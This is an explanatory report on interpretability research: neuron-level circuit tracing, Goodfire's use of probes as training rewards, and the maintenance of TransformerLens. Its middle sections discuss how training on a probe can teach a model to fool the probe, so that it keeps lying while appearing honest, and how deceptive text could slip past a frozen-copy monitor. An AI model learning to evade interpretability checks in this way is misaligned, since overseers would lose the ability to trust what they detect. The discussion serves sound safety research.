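Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse than they are. Many had used the output of a layer's neuron block, where the neurons' activations are already mixed together. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They also changed how they estimated each neuron's contribution, which is roughly

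contribution = change in activation × sensitivity of *m* to that neuron

The change is the difference between the two sentences in a pair. The usual method measures sensitivity by working backwards through the network several times, ten in this experiment, and averaging the results. Transluce's method, RelP, needs only one backward pass because it treats the network as linear around the sentence in question. With RelP, about 200 of the model's approximately 459,000 such neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, matching the autoencoder features.

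The connections were harder to reduce. Arora and colleagues had to keep about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 most important neurons to get faithfulness above 80 percent.

Their second experiment used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. RelP picked out 257 neurons, and the researchers selected 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing any of the other groups also changed the answer, except for the group representing the general idea of a state. For most of a set of 50 such questions, adjusting one neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

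Neurons are also more accurate, because they are part of the model, while a trained component only approximates it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* reports a token accuracy of 59 percent for the company's best cross-layer transcoder. This means roughly that when the transcoder replaced the model's neurons, the model predicted the same next token as the original 59 percent of the time.

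*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), by other researchers, reaches a similar conclusion about neurons. The team knew of no public transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 9B, two widely used models. A laboratory that can't afford to train such components can use them only on models for which someone else has released them, but every open-weight model comes with neurons. In a comment on Transluce's fundraising appeal, Neel Nanda, who helped create Gemma Scope 2, praised the appeal's argument that circuit tracing works well without transcoders.

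The neuron method still takes work. People need descriptions of the neurons to make sense of a circuit, and Transluce had already produced these for Llama 3.1 8B in 2024. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their finding that neurons were as good as autoencoder features also depended on autoencoders that other teams had paid to train.

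### Whether small models are a reliable guide

Results on small models may not hold for large ones. Google DeepMind gives this as a reason for covering models up to 27 billion parameters in Gemma Scope 2, since some behaviours appear only at scale. Its example is a biology model of that size that helped to find a possible new way to treat cancer. Google DeepMind did not train Gemma Scope 2 on that model, so the example shows only that larger models can do new things, not that interpretability methods stop working on them.

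Earlier research on GPT-2 small had favoured transcoders over autoencoders, but on Gemma 2 2B transcoders damaged the model's predictions more than autoencoders did. *Gemma Scope* (2024) suggests that transcoders may work less well on larger models or newer designs, but it also mentions differences in training and possible programming errors, so size may not be the cause.

There is also evidence that methods carry over from small models to large ones. Anthropic's early work on sparse autoencoders in 2023 used a model with one layer and 512 neurons, and Goodfire later used the technique to steer Kimi. Particular findings sometimes carry over too. The six groups of neurons that Transluce found in the Dallas circuit match the groups of features that Anthropic had found in one of its commercial models, even though Transluce used a different model and method. However, recalling a state capital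 is a simple task that small models do well. Studying how a model plans a long deception requires a model capable of attempting one.

Arora and colleagues expect their approach to be practical for large models because it doesn't need to load autoencoders into memory, but they tested it only on models with 2, 8 and 9 billion parameters. Kimi's experts contain about 47 million neurons, roughly a hundred times as many as Llama 3.1 8B. Transluce chose the best of 20 candidate descriptions for each Llama neuron. Doing the same for Kimi would require more than 900 million candidates. A laboratory could avoid most of this work by describing only the neurons that appear in a particular circuit.

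RelP would still need new software, since it has to work backwards through the model and programs like SGLang are built only to run models forwards. For a nonprofit that wanted to try this on Kimi, the engineers would probably cost more than the GPUs.

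## Goodfire's publications and the dispute over using interpretability in training

Like Transluce, Goodfire returned to ordinary neurons, and in October 2026 it published an essay making the boldest case for studying them. The essay is public, but Goodfire is more selective about releasing its tools. Its most disputed research uses interpretability to train models, which some safety researchers fear will make interpretability less useful for checking those models.

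### What outsiders get

Goodfire often publishes a method without everything needed to use it. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a language model using probes. The researchers put examples of the model's corrected answers online, but the main text provides neither code nor the trained probes. In June 2026 Goodfire announced a method for predicting what a model would learn from a dataset before training on it. Goodfire explained the method in a blog post but put the tool in Silico, and users had to request access.

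Goodfire's research on neurons gives outsiders more to explore. Nick Cammarata's essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), links to a vision model that readers can browse. Its technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), comes with a public atlas of neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

The table sorts some of Goodfire's main outputs by what an outsider can get.

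| Output | Date | Available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders for two Llama models | January 2025 | Trained weights |
| Autoencoders for DeepSeek's R1 | 2025 | Trained weights |
| Stochastic parameter decomposition | June 2025 | Paper and code |
| Prasad and colleagues on probes as rewards | February 2026 | Paper and sample answers |
| Parameter decomposition of a language model | April 2026 | Paper and code |
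| Dataset debugging | June 2026 | Blog post, with the tool in Silico |
| Cammarata on neurons | October 2026 | Essay and browsable vision model |
| Monitor for Baseten | October 2026 | Product only |
| Tigges and colleagues on neurons | November 2026 | Paper and browsable atlas |

Goodfire tends to give away basic science and sell tools that save customers work, but there are exceptions. It released the Llama autoencoders for free while still selling access to them through Ember. Goodfire retired its autoencoder demo and API in February 2026, according to its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*. That would have stopped any project that relied on the company's servers, but researchers who had downloaded the free copies could keep using them.

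A detailed description can also help others rebuild a tool. When Goodfire replicated circuit tracing on GPT-2 small, it reported the public dataset it used, the amount of text (100 million tokens) and the number of features (589,824). Another laboratory could use these details to train a similar transcoder, though it would have to pay for the computing.

Goodfire has a loose policy on withholding work. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, published the post *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* in December 2024, which Goodfire lists on its blog. He returned to the subject in February 2026 in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, writing that he expected the company to release "substantial amounts" of its interpretability work. He gave no criteria for withholding work, so the company can decide case by case.

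### Cammarata's case for reading neurons

Cammarata helped create the view he now rejects. In 2020, he and other researchers described a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers came to explain such neurons by superposition. On this theory, a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neuron, which does little harm if they rarely occur together. If so, researchers need something like a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts.

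Cammarata looked again at the cat-and-car neuron and concluded that it detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes suppress it. Cammarata thinks most apparently muddled neurons developed similarly, starting with one pattern and branching out to related ones. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

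Such explanations are easy to find in hindsight, because an ingenious observer can connect almost any two things. Cammarata has better evidence from retraining InceptionV1. The original model's last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. He changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, but kept the size and training data the same, and he finds 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If the original network had mixed concepts because it had too few neurons, changing the architecture without adding neurons should not have helped so much. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small ones represented broader categories, such as many kinds of car, but did not appear to mix unrelated things.

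### From 1.7 percent to 70 percent

Cammarata's most quoted language-model result concerns GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. In 2023, his team at OpenAI interpreted 1.7 percent of them, or about 5,200. In 2026, according to Hindustan Times, he used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons and judged that about 70 percent had one main meaning.

These figures measure different things. In the 2023 project, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of its much older model (Willison, 2023). GPT-4 saw text that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. A language model then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the researchers scored the predictions against the actual activations. A low score could mean that the neuron had no clear meaning, that GPT-4 had explained it badly, or that the second model was poor at predicting activations.

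The 2026 figure comes from judging whether a neuron has one main meaning. A neuron can meet that standard and still be hard to predict. Cammarata describes one that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. "The Titanic" is a fair summary of its main meaning, but a model given only that phrase would predict the weaker activations badly.

With 500 neurons, sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the definition matters much more than the sample size. A fair comparison would apply the 2023 scoring method to the new descriptions of the same neurons.

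Cammarata also gives figures for Qwen3-32B, a much newer model. He estimates that about 90 percent of its "neuron poles" have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Counting the sides separately raises the score, because a neuron with one meaning on each side counts as two clean poles. In *I Can See Everything*, the newsletter writer Zvi thought the essay important but warned that the earlier 1.7 percent figure and the 90 percent figure were not directly comparable. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says the numbers depend on the chosen thresholds.

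### Stricter tests of the neurons

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata and McGrath, tested whether descriptions of neurons could predict the neurons' responses, which is harder than explaining them in hindsight. They gave a language model a neuron's description and asked whether the neuron would respond to a given passage. The model was right 95 percent of the time, but the comparison passages were random text. A passage about Colorado is much easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah.

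They also switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that the procedure could have repaired. This test is more convincing than the first because the description has to capture how strongly the neuron responds to each word. The language model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

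Another experiment tested how many neurons the model needs at once. Like Kimi, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses only a few of its experts for each token. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8 percent of activations in those experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 percent. If a model relies mostly on a few strong activations, researchers may be able to ignore the weaker ones that are hardest to explain.

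This result came from a single model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same 2.9 percent limit fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many for each token. Explaining an answer from a larger model therefore means following more neurons, even though individual neurons may get clearer as models grow.

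*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), produced in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, supports Cammarata from outside Goodfire. It examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but promotes the word "John" in both cases. Transluce's public description of this neuron, released in 2024, does not mention John because it covers only what activates the neuron.

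Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still seem to him to mix several meanings. He also objects that researchers could describe every neuron correctly and still miss what neurons do in combination. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks might form part of a plan to take over the world when they fire together. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and a real plan could involve hundreds of neurons at a time.

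Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it proceeds, because each neuron's explanation has to fit those of the neurons around it. This constraint may well speed up the search, but it doesn't guarantee that the unexplained part contains nothing dangerous.

Neurons can already help with safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models.

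### Choosing what a model learns

Cammarata's research is meant to explain models that have already been trained. Intentional design, Goodfire's other main programme, uses such explanations during training. A developer normally trains a model, tests it, changes the data or the scoring, and trains again. McGrath wants to see what each example would teach the model and choose which parts it learns.

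He illustrates this in Goodfire's essay with text in which a model solves arithmetic problems while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts would improve its arithmetic and also make it talk like a pirate all the time. Goodfire estimated how much the text would affect each feature of a sparse autoencoder by calculating

effect on feature = average over tokens of *a* × (*d* · *g*)

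Here *a* is the feature's activation on a token, *d* is its direction in the model's activation space, and *g* is the gradient, which shows how a small change in each activation would change the model's error. A large result means training on this text would strongly affect that feature. The features affected included some for arithmetic and pirate speech, but also one for phrases beginning with "So".

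McGrath says it doesn't work to simply delete the pirate direction from the gradient and train on what is left, because training on the text still rewards pirate speech and the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that don't work against what the model learns from the data, a principle it calls "not fighting backprop". Backprop, short for backpropagation, is the procedure that computes the gradient.

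If this worked reliably, a developer could correct a model with a sentence such as "stop talking like a pirate" instead of building a new dataset. McGrath also imagines a language model that monitors each step of training and uses written principles to select what the model being trained should learn. Goodfire is still far from this. Its current techniques can shape fairly simple behaviours and alter small circuits.

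### A probe as the source of a reward

*Features as Rewards*, the first detailed example of intentional design, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This works well in mathematics or programming, where a computer can easily check the answer, but checking a biography takes a web search for every claim. Prasad and colleagues wanted a probe to do most of that checking.

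The researchers used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model, and the roughly 20,000 questions that Obeso and colleagues had assembled for their hallucination probe. Gemma wrote long answers, and Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims and searched the web to check them. The researchers used these labels to train one probe to find where each claim begins and ends, and another to estimate the chance that Gemma had made it up.

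Whenever the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to reconsider it in a separate prompt and choose whether to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's judgements, scored the retractions and corrections. The reward was

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

An unchanged copy of Gemma scored legibility and relevance. The reward multiplied these two scores by the probe's score, so the model could not get a high reward for gibberish that happened to score well on the probe. The researchers also pushed the model towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions, since admitting a mistake is easier than correcting it.

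The model being trained (the student) wrote each response, and a frozen copy of Gemma, whose weights did not change, processed the text. The probes scored the response using the frozen copy's activations. The student therefore could not raise its score just by rearranging its own activations.

After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. For this figure, the student wrote 32 versions of each retraction or correction, and the system used the probes to pick the best. Prasad and colleagues break down the 58 percentage points as follows:

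| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The student makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Retractions and corrections deal with false claims | 13 |
| Corrections already in the text make later claims more reliable | 35 |

Only the first of these reductions remains if a developer uses the trained model without the probes. The largest comes from inserting corrections while the model is writing, which apparently makes it more cautious afterwards. Even the original Gemma achieved a reduction of roughly 31 percent with the same monitoring and inserted corrections. Training clearly improved the system, but the headline figure reflects monitoring more than changes in the model itself.

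The monitoring found only 56 percent of all false claims, though about 85 percent of the claims it flagged were false. Of the false claims it found, the student corrected 22 percent, retracted 36 percent and handled the other 42 percent badly.

Prasad and colleagues checked whether the student had simply become vaguer. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Its scores on most standard tests barely changed, although it lost two points on MMLU. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, and the researchers estimated that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. Probes also beat Gemma's own written ratings by almost 15 percentage points when used to choose among 256 attempts. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about accuracy that its written ratings don't reliably reflect.

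### Why critics object

Training a model on an interpretability signal may make that signal less reliable as evidence about the model. Suppose two numbers inside a model both indicate that it is lying, and a probe measures only the first. Training the model to lower the probe's score can push the first number to zero and leave the second unchanged. The model still lies, but the probe classifies it as honest. A real model has thousands of numbers in each layer, so it can store the same information in many places.

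Developers could lose more than a single probe this way. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed using interpretability as a test set. Developers would train a model by other means, then look inside it to check whether training had produced what they wanted. A model trained on the interpretability signal could pass that test without having learned what the test was meant to measure.

*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, an online forum post, raised this objection and asked whether readers thought Goodfire was managing the risk properly. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that he had no opinion on Goodfire but thought some AI designs could safely connect interpretability to rewards. He compared this to compassion in the human brain.

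Some evidence supports the critics' mechanism. McGrath accepts that the naive method of sending the gradient straight back through the probe teaches the model to fool the probe. In his pirate example, a model also finds a new way to represent something that training tried to block. Shone and Dunlap found a similar problem in "unlearning", which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead. Those methods did not use a probe as a reward, so this result supports the objection only by analogy.

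### Goodfire's reply and its limits

McGrath's main reply is that simple changes to the method, such as using the frozen copy, prevent the problem. In Goodfire's experiments, the frozen copy kept working through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and McGrath was surprised that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained student.

That surprise is partly unwarranted, because training never rewarded the student for changing the readings of the two probes that find hallucinations. The other two probes, which supplied the reward, provide a better test. Prasad and colleagues found that these probes were about as good at choosing retractions and corrections when run on the student's activations as when run on the frozen copy's. This is evidence against the strongest form of the objection, but it comes from a single training run, and the researchers concede that longer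 or stronger training might change the result.

The student also made fewer false claims when judged by Gemini with web search rather than by the probe. But Gemini had also supplied the labels for training the probes, so any systematic mistakes it made could have affected both the reward and the evaluation. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

It is less clear that the method would work for deception. The frozen copy receives only the text the student has written, so the probe measures how the original Gemma represents that text. This is useful for factual errors, because both models have learned roughly the same facts, but it gives the frozen copy no access to the student's intentions. If the student learned to write deceptive text that the original model represented as honest, it would receive a good score. Training also gave the student little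 reward for making up a date, whereas a deceptive answer can help a model achieve something else that training rewards.

McGrath's other reply is to train with some interpretability tools and test with others. Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition would suit training because running them repeatedly takes little computing power. Before release, developers would use slower methods, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, also expects researchers to need several tools. He told The Cognitive Revolution that neurons already look fairly manageable, while attention may need parameter decomposition.

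This is a sensible precaution, but tools that look different can fail together. McGrath admits that the most successful ones share an assumption about how models represent information. If a model learns to store information in a way that violates this assumption, all of them may miss it. Cammarata's research could help because it doesn't require the trained dictionary of features that sparse autoencoders need. But this kind of training could also change what the neurons mean, so researchers would need to test them afterward.

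### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would use a behaviour that the model benefits from hiding and that the researchers can verify without looking inside. They could train a model to give false answers in situations where this earns a higher reward, using questions whose answers they know. They would then make three copies and try to remove the habit in different ways:

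- One copy is rewarded according to the known answers, without a probe.
- The second is rewarded by a probe that reads a frozen copy, as in Goodfire's method.
- The third receives its gradient directly through a probe on its own activations, which should fail if the critics are right about the mechanism.

The researchers would stop each copy when it had reached the same rate of false answers. They would then examine all three with interpretability tools that had played no part in training, and calculate

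miss rate = false answers that the tools fail to flag / all false answers

Suppose each copy still gives 100 false answers in 10,000. If the tools miss 20 of them in the first copy and 80 in the second, Goodfire's method has made the remaining deception harder to find. If they miss about 20 in both, it has reduced deception without weakening the independent check. The researchers would have to repeat the comparison with longer training and larger models, because a method can pass the first comparison and still fail under those conditions.

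*Features as Rewards* does not settle the question because it lacks the first copy and studies a behaviour that the model has little reason to hide. But the low cost of its rewards suggests that a nonprofit could afford the experiment on a model of similar size. Goodfire could make the experiment easier by releasing its probes and training code.

### Commercial incentives

Goodfire has an obvious commercial reason to pursue intentional design. McGrath's essay appeared on 5 February 2026, the day Goodfire announced its $150 million round, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* describes the programme as a new pillar of the company's research agenda, announced with the funding. Developers spend far more on training models than on explaining them. A method that cuts the cost of rewards by a factor of ninety is easier to sell than an independent inspection, which might delay a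 product.

The scientific case for using interpretability in training does not depend on Goodfire's sales. Developers lack easy ways to check many of the behaviours they care about, and training on a single score leaves out most of what a human expert could tell a model. McGrath also argues that intentional design gives researchers a practical way to measure progress in interpretability, by checking whether its tools make training produce the intended result. That would help a field with few convincing benchmarks, provided researchers can distinguish a model that has changed from one that has only learned to appear changed.

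Researchers outside Goodfire are working on similar ideas. McGrath credits several methods that influenced the company:

- Gradient routing confines what a model learns from certain data to a chosen part of the network. AE Studio's project with Anthropic on removable modules has a similar aim.
- Concept ablation fine-tuning suppresses unwanted concepts inside a model while it learns a new task.
- Preventative steering adds an unwanted trait artificially during training, so that the model has less reason to learn it.

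None of these uses a probe's score as a reward, so they don't answer the objection to *Features as Rewards*. They do show that researchers with no stake in Goodfire's products are interested in using a model's internals to shape its training.

Publishing free research can also help Goodfire commercially. During the acquisition talks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. A free essay seems to have made the company more attractive to a buyer. Goodfire has less to gain from publishing evidence that its training methods make models harder to inspect. It may still do so, since customers would eventually discover a serious fault, but an outside laboratory could test for this first without risking any sales.

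## TransformerLens and other open tools: who builds and maintains them

To test Goodfire's training methods, an outside laboratory would need software that records and changes a model's activations. Many researchers use TransformerLens for this, a free library that different individuals have maintained in turn since 2022.

TransformerLens attaches hooks to a language model, small functions that run when the computation reaches a given point. A hook can save the activations there, which ordinary software for running models discards, or replace them. For example, a researcher can run a model on "The parents", save the activations at one layer, and insert them while the model processes "The parent". If the model now prefers "are" to "is", those activations carried the information that the noun was plural.

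Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after he left Anthropic's interpretability team and tried to do research on his own. In a note on the project's main page, he recalls being "extremely frustrated" by the existing open-source tools. Plenty of free software could run or train models, but very little let researchers examine their internals. Nanda borrowed heavily from the interface of Garcon, Anthropic's in-house tool, which Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah had built.

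In 2025 a supporter wrote on Manifund that more than 500 public code repositories relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. ARENA, an online course for people entering the field, uses it to teach interpretability. Jacob Steinhardt, who later co-founded Transluce, co-wrote two of the early papers that used it. The package had 19,775 downloads a week in April 2026, according to DepScope's automated report *transformer_lens*. The number of users is probably much smaller, because automated tests often download a package again each time they run.

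### Four maintainers and a $30,000 appeal

Joseph Bloom, who now leads work on model transparency at the UK government's AI Security Institute, maintained the library after Nanda. Bryce Meyer had taken over by mid-2024. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer describes himself as a software engineer with almost 15 years' experience, in areas from embedded computing to API design. He needed to step back in early 2026, and Jonah Larson, who had worked with him on other software, became the main maintainer that February. The library has survived these changes, but each new maintainer had to learn how it worked.

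A few people do most of the work on TransformerLens. Its *Releases* page lists ten contributors to versions 2.9.0 to 2.15.1, which came out between November 2024 and the spring of 2025. Meyer and Fabian, a programmer Meyer was mentoring, apparently made 34 of the 43 listed changes. The other eight made one or two each.

The $30,000 listed on Manifund was a fundraising target, not a grant. Meyer asked for $13,000 for two months' work on a new version, with $10,000 for himself and $3,000 for Fabian. The full $30,000 would have let him manage the library for the rest of 2025. Nanda, who had suggested the application, paid for the two months, and Austin Chen of Manifund added a small donation. Meyer later reported that full-time development was funded until the end of the year, but he did not name the source. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) does not name a funder for his own work either.

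Meyer's $5,000 a month comes to $60,000 a year, less than a quarter of the lowest salary Transluce has advertised for researchers and engineers. The full $30,000 would have been 0.02 percent of Goodfire's latest funding round. Nanda disclosed that some of his projects would benefit from the new version, although he would not profit financially. He works at Google DeepMind, so TransformerLens, like Transluce, has received money from an employee of a frontier developer.

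### How soon it supports new models

The dates in piwheels' *transformer-lens*, a list of the package's releases, make it possible to measure how long users waited for particular models.

| Model | Weights published | Support in TransformerLens | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 19 September 2024 | 14 December 2024 | 86 days |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 December 2024 | 31 December 2024 | 25 days |
| Phi-4 | 8 January 2025 | By 5 February 2025 | At most 28 days |
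| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | July 2026 | About 15 months |

A month's delay in supporting a new model hardly matters for most research, but TransformerLens's first version of that support did not always work properly. A compatibility fix for Llama 3.3 70B arrived on 20 February 2025, 76 days after Meta published the model. Support for Llama 4 took far longer, partly because that model's design differs more from earlier Llama models.

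The delays arose largely because, up to version 2, the maintainers had to translate every new model design into TransformerLens's own implementation of a transformer. This shared implementation let researchers write an experiment once and run it on any supported model. But each translation took a lot of work, and a small difference from the original model could introduce an error. According to Larson, support fell behind the field while requests for particular models piled up.

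### What version 3.0 changed

TransformerLens 3.0, released in April 2026, uses the original code from Hugging Face's library and adds an adapter for each architecture, the basic design that a family of models shares. The attention unit may be named "self_attn" in one model's code and "attention" in another's. TransformerLens uses the adapters to find each part, so the same hooks work on both.

Meyer counted about 200 supported models in version 2, and version 3.0 launched with about 9,000. Most of this growth comes from variants of the same architectures, such as the many retrained copies of Llama that people upload. The number of architectures, a better measure of what the maintainers achieved, grew from roughly two dozen to 48. The work also took much longer than planned. In the appeal, Meyer expected to start beta testing within two months, but Larson says the whole change took more than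 a year.

Version 3.0 also created work for existing users. Earlier versions adjusted a model's weights when loading it, for instance by merging the constants of a normalization step into the next layer. These adjustments are meant to leave the model's predictions unchanged, but they change some internal numbers that researchers study. Version 3.0 keeps the original weights, so the same experiment can give different readings unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. The TransformerLens migration guide shows old and new code side by side, and simple projects need only a few lines changed.

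People can still load models the old way, but this is risky. TransformerLens' *Contributing* warned in June 2026 that the main acceptance tests for the old method were switched off because of a fault in the testing system, so changes to it "land essentially untested". The maintainers intend to remove the method in the next major version. Anyone who wants to rerun an early experiment exactly will then have to install an old release or rewrite the code.

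### Large models

TransformerLens 3.0 launched without a way to split a model across several GPUs. That made it unsuitable for Llama 3.3 70B on most hardware, because the weights alone take about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight. The old loading route had experimental support for splitting models, and the maintainers had added support to the new route by August 2026.

A model that loads in TransformerLens may not run correctly. The change log in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* describes tests that compare the library's results with the original model's. In July 2026 the maintainers ran these tests on ordinary processors at four bytes per parameter, which limited them to models of up to about 10 billion parameters. By then, 1,109 of the 15,585 models that TransformerLens listed as supported, or 7 percent, had passed.

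For architectures that exist only in large sizes, the maintainers test a miniature model with the same structure and random weights. This catches many errors, such as an adapter that has the wrong location for a component, but misses others. The miniature version of Arcee AI's Trinity passed every test, but when the maintainers tried a real Trinity model with 6 billion parameters, the compatibility mode raised its prediction error from 2.34 to 10.87. This is equivalent to going from choosing among about ten equally likely tokens to choosing among more than 50,000. The maintainers turned off the faulty adjustment for this architecture, but similar faults could remain in models that nobody has tested at full size.

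TransformerLens keeps up reasonably well with small models. For a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, a researcher would have to check its adapter before trusting the results. When Goodfire studied Kimi, it modified SGLang instead of using TransformerLens.

### Do AI coding agents make this cheap?

If an AI agent can write an adapter in an afternoon, donors may no longer need to pay for open tools. TransformerLens is a good test of this argument. In July 2026 the project added dozens of architectures at once, and its log lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as co-author. The additions include translation and speech models, a model trained on DNA, the original GPT from 2018, and Llama 4, which users had waited fifteen months for.

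The sweep also improved the existing software by uncovering a fault involving dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero. TransformerLens had left dropout switched on while people were studying models, so two runs of any model configured to use it could give different results on the same text. This kind of error can spoil an experiment without producing a warning, and human contributors had missed it.

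Before the sweep, the project knew of 514 architectures on Hugging Face that it did not support. It removed 49 from that list, but an updated search found 19 new ones, leaving 484. Many of these probably have few users.

Agents also make mistakes that someone has to catch. In another case, a contributor working with Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code to load saved results from a related tool. The code would have rejected real files because it required a field called "n_prompts", while those files use "n_done". An earlier test missed the problem because it didn't use the real format. The contributor corrected the code after Larson reviewed it.

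Agents have clearly reduced the work of writing adapters, which used to be the biggest obstacle. The maintainers still have to decide which models matter, review the code and find hardware to test it on. At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, testing 100 large models for an hour each on eight rented GPUs would cost only $2,400. Paying someone to set up the tests and investigate the failures would probably cost more.

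A researcher could also skip the library and ask an agent to write hooks for a single model. That is practical for a quick experiment, but other researchers would have to check the private code before they could trust or reuse the result. A shared library becomes more useful when code is easy to produce but hard to trust, provided somebody keeps testing the library.

### Tools released by companies

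Companies also give away interpretability tools. Goodfire released its sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on 10 January 2025, in a post by Dan Balsam, Tom McGrath and three colleagues. Users still needed other software to run Llama and record its activations. TransformerLens, which can do both, was not fully compatible with the larger model until a fix six weeks later.

A trained autoencoder needs little maintenance because the model it describes doesn't change, but it becomes outdated when researchers move on to newer models. Meta published Llama 4 less than three months after Goodfire's release, and the Llama 3 autoencoders are no use on it. Outsiders can't update them, because a new model requires training new autoencoders. Goodfire has moved on to other methods, but the files remain useful for studying the two aging Llama 3 models they were made for.

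Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote most of the open-source circuit-tracing library that the company released in May 2025. The library uses transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which features influenced one another as a model produced its next word. Anthropic had developed the method on its own closed models, and the library let outsiders apply it to small open-weight ones. Outsiders could also trace circuits in a web browser through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

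In 2026, a year after the release, Neuronpedia's menu still listed its Circuit Tracer and marked it as updated, so someone was still working on at least the browser version. Anthropic's release reached many people through this website, which Anthropic did not have to build. Donors have paid for much of the site. According to Manifund's review of its past grants, Neuronpedia began as a game, and its first outside money was a $2,500 grant in July 2023. It later became a set of open interpretability tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use, with money from several charitable funds and OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants programme.

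That July, Bloom received $25,000, which paid for six months of research. In that time he released SAELens, a companion to TransformerLens for working with sparse autoencoders, and worked with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope. People like Bloom made even Google's much larger releases easier for outsiders to use.

### How Goodfire used Ai2's open data

Goodfire has benefited from a nonprofit's openness too. In June 2026 it announced predictive data debugging, a method for predicting what a model will learn from a dataset. It developed the method on Olmo 3, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that publishes its models' data, training recipes and weights.

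The study concerned preference training, a late stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of answers. Each pair contains a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. In a common form of this training, the developer adjusts the model to increase

gap = log *p*(preferred answer) − log *p*(rejected answer)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives that answer. Nobody tells the model why one answer is better. The preferred answer may be clearer, shorter, more polite or more willing to carry out a dangerous request, and the training can reinforce any of these differences. With hundreds of thousands of pairs, developers can't work out the combined effect by reading them.

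Preference training made Olmo more capable in general but also more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions framed as fiction. Goodfire traced part of this change to pairs in Dolci, Ai2's preference dataset, in which the preferred answer encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. The researchers could identify the individual examples, make targeted changes and measure whether Olmo became safer without losing its other gains.

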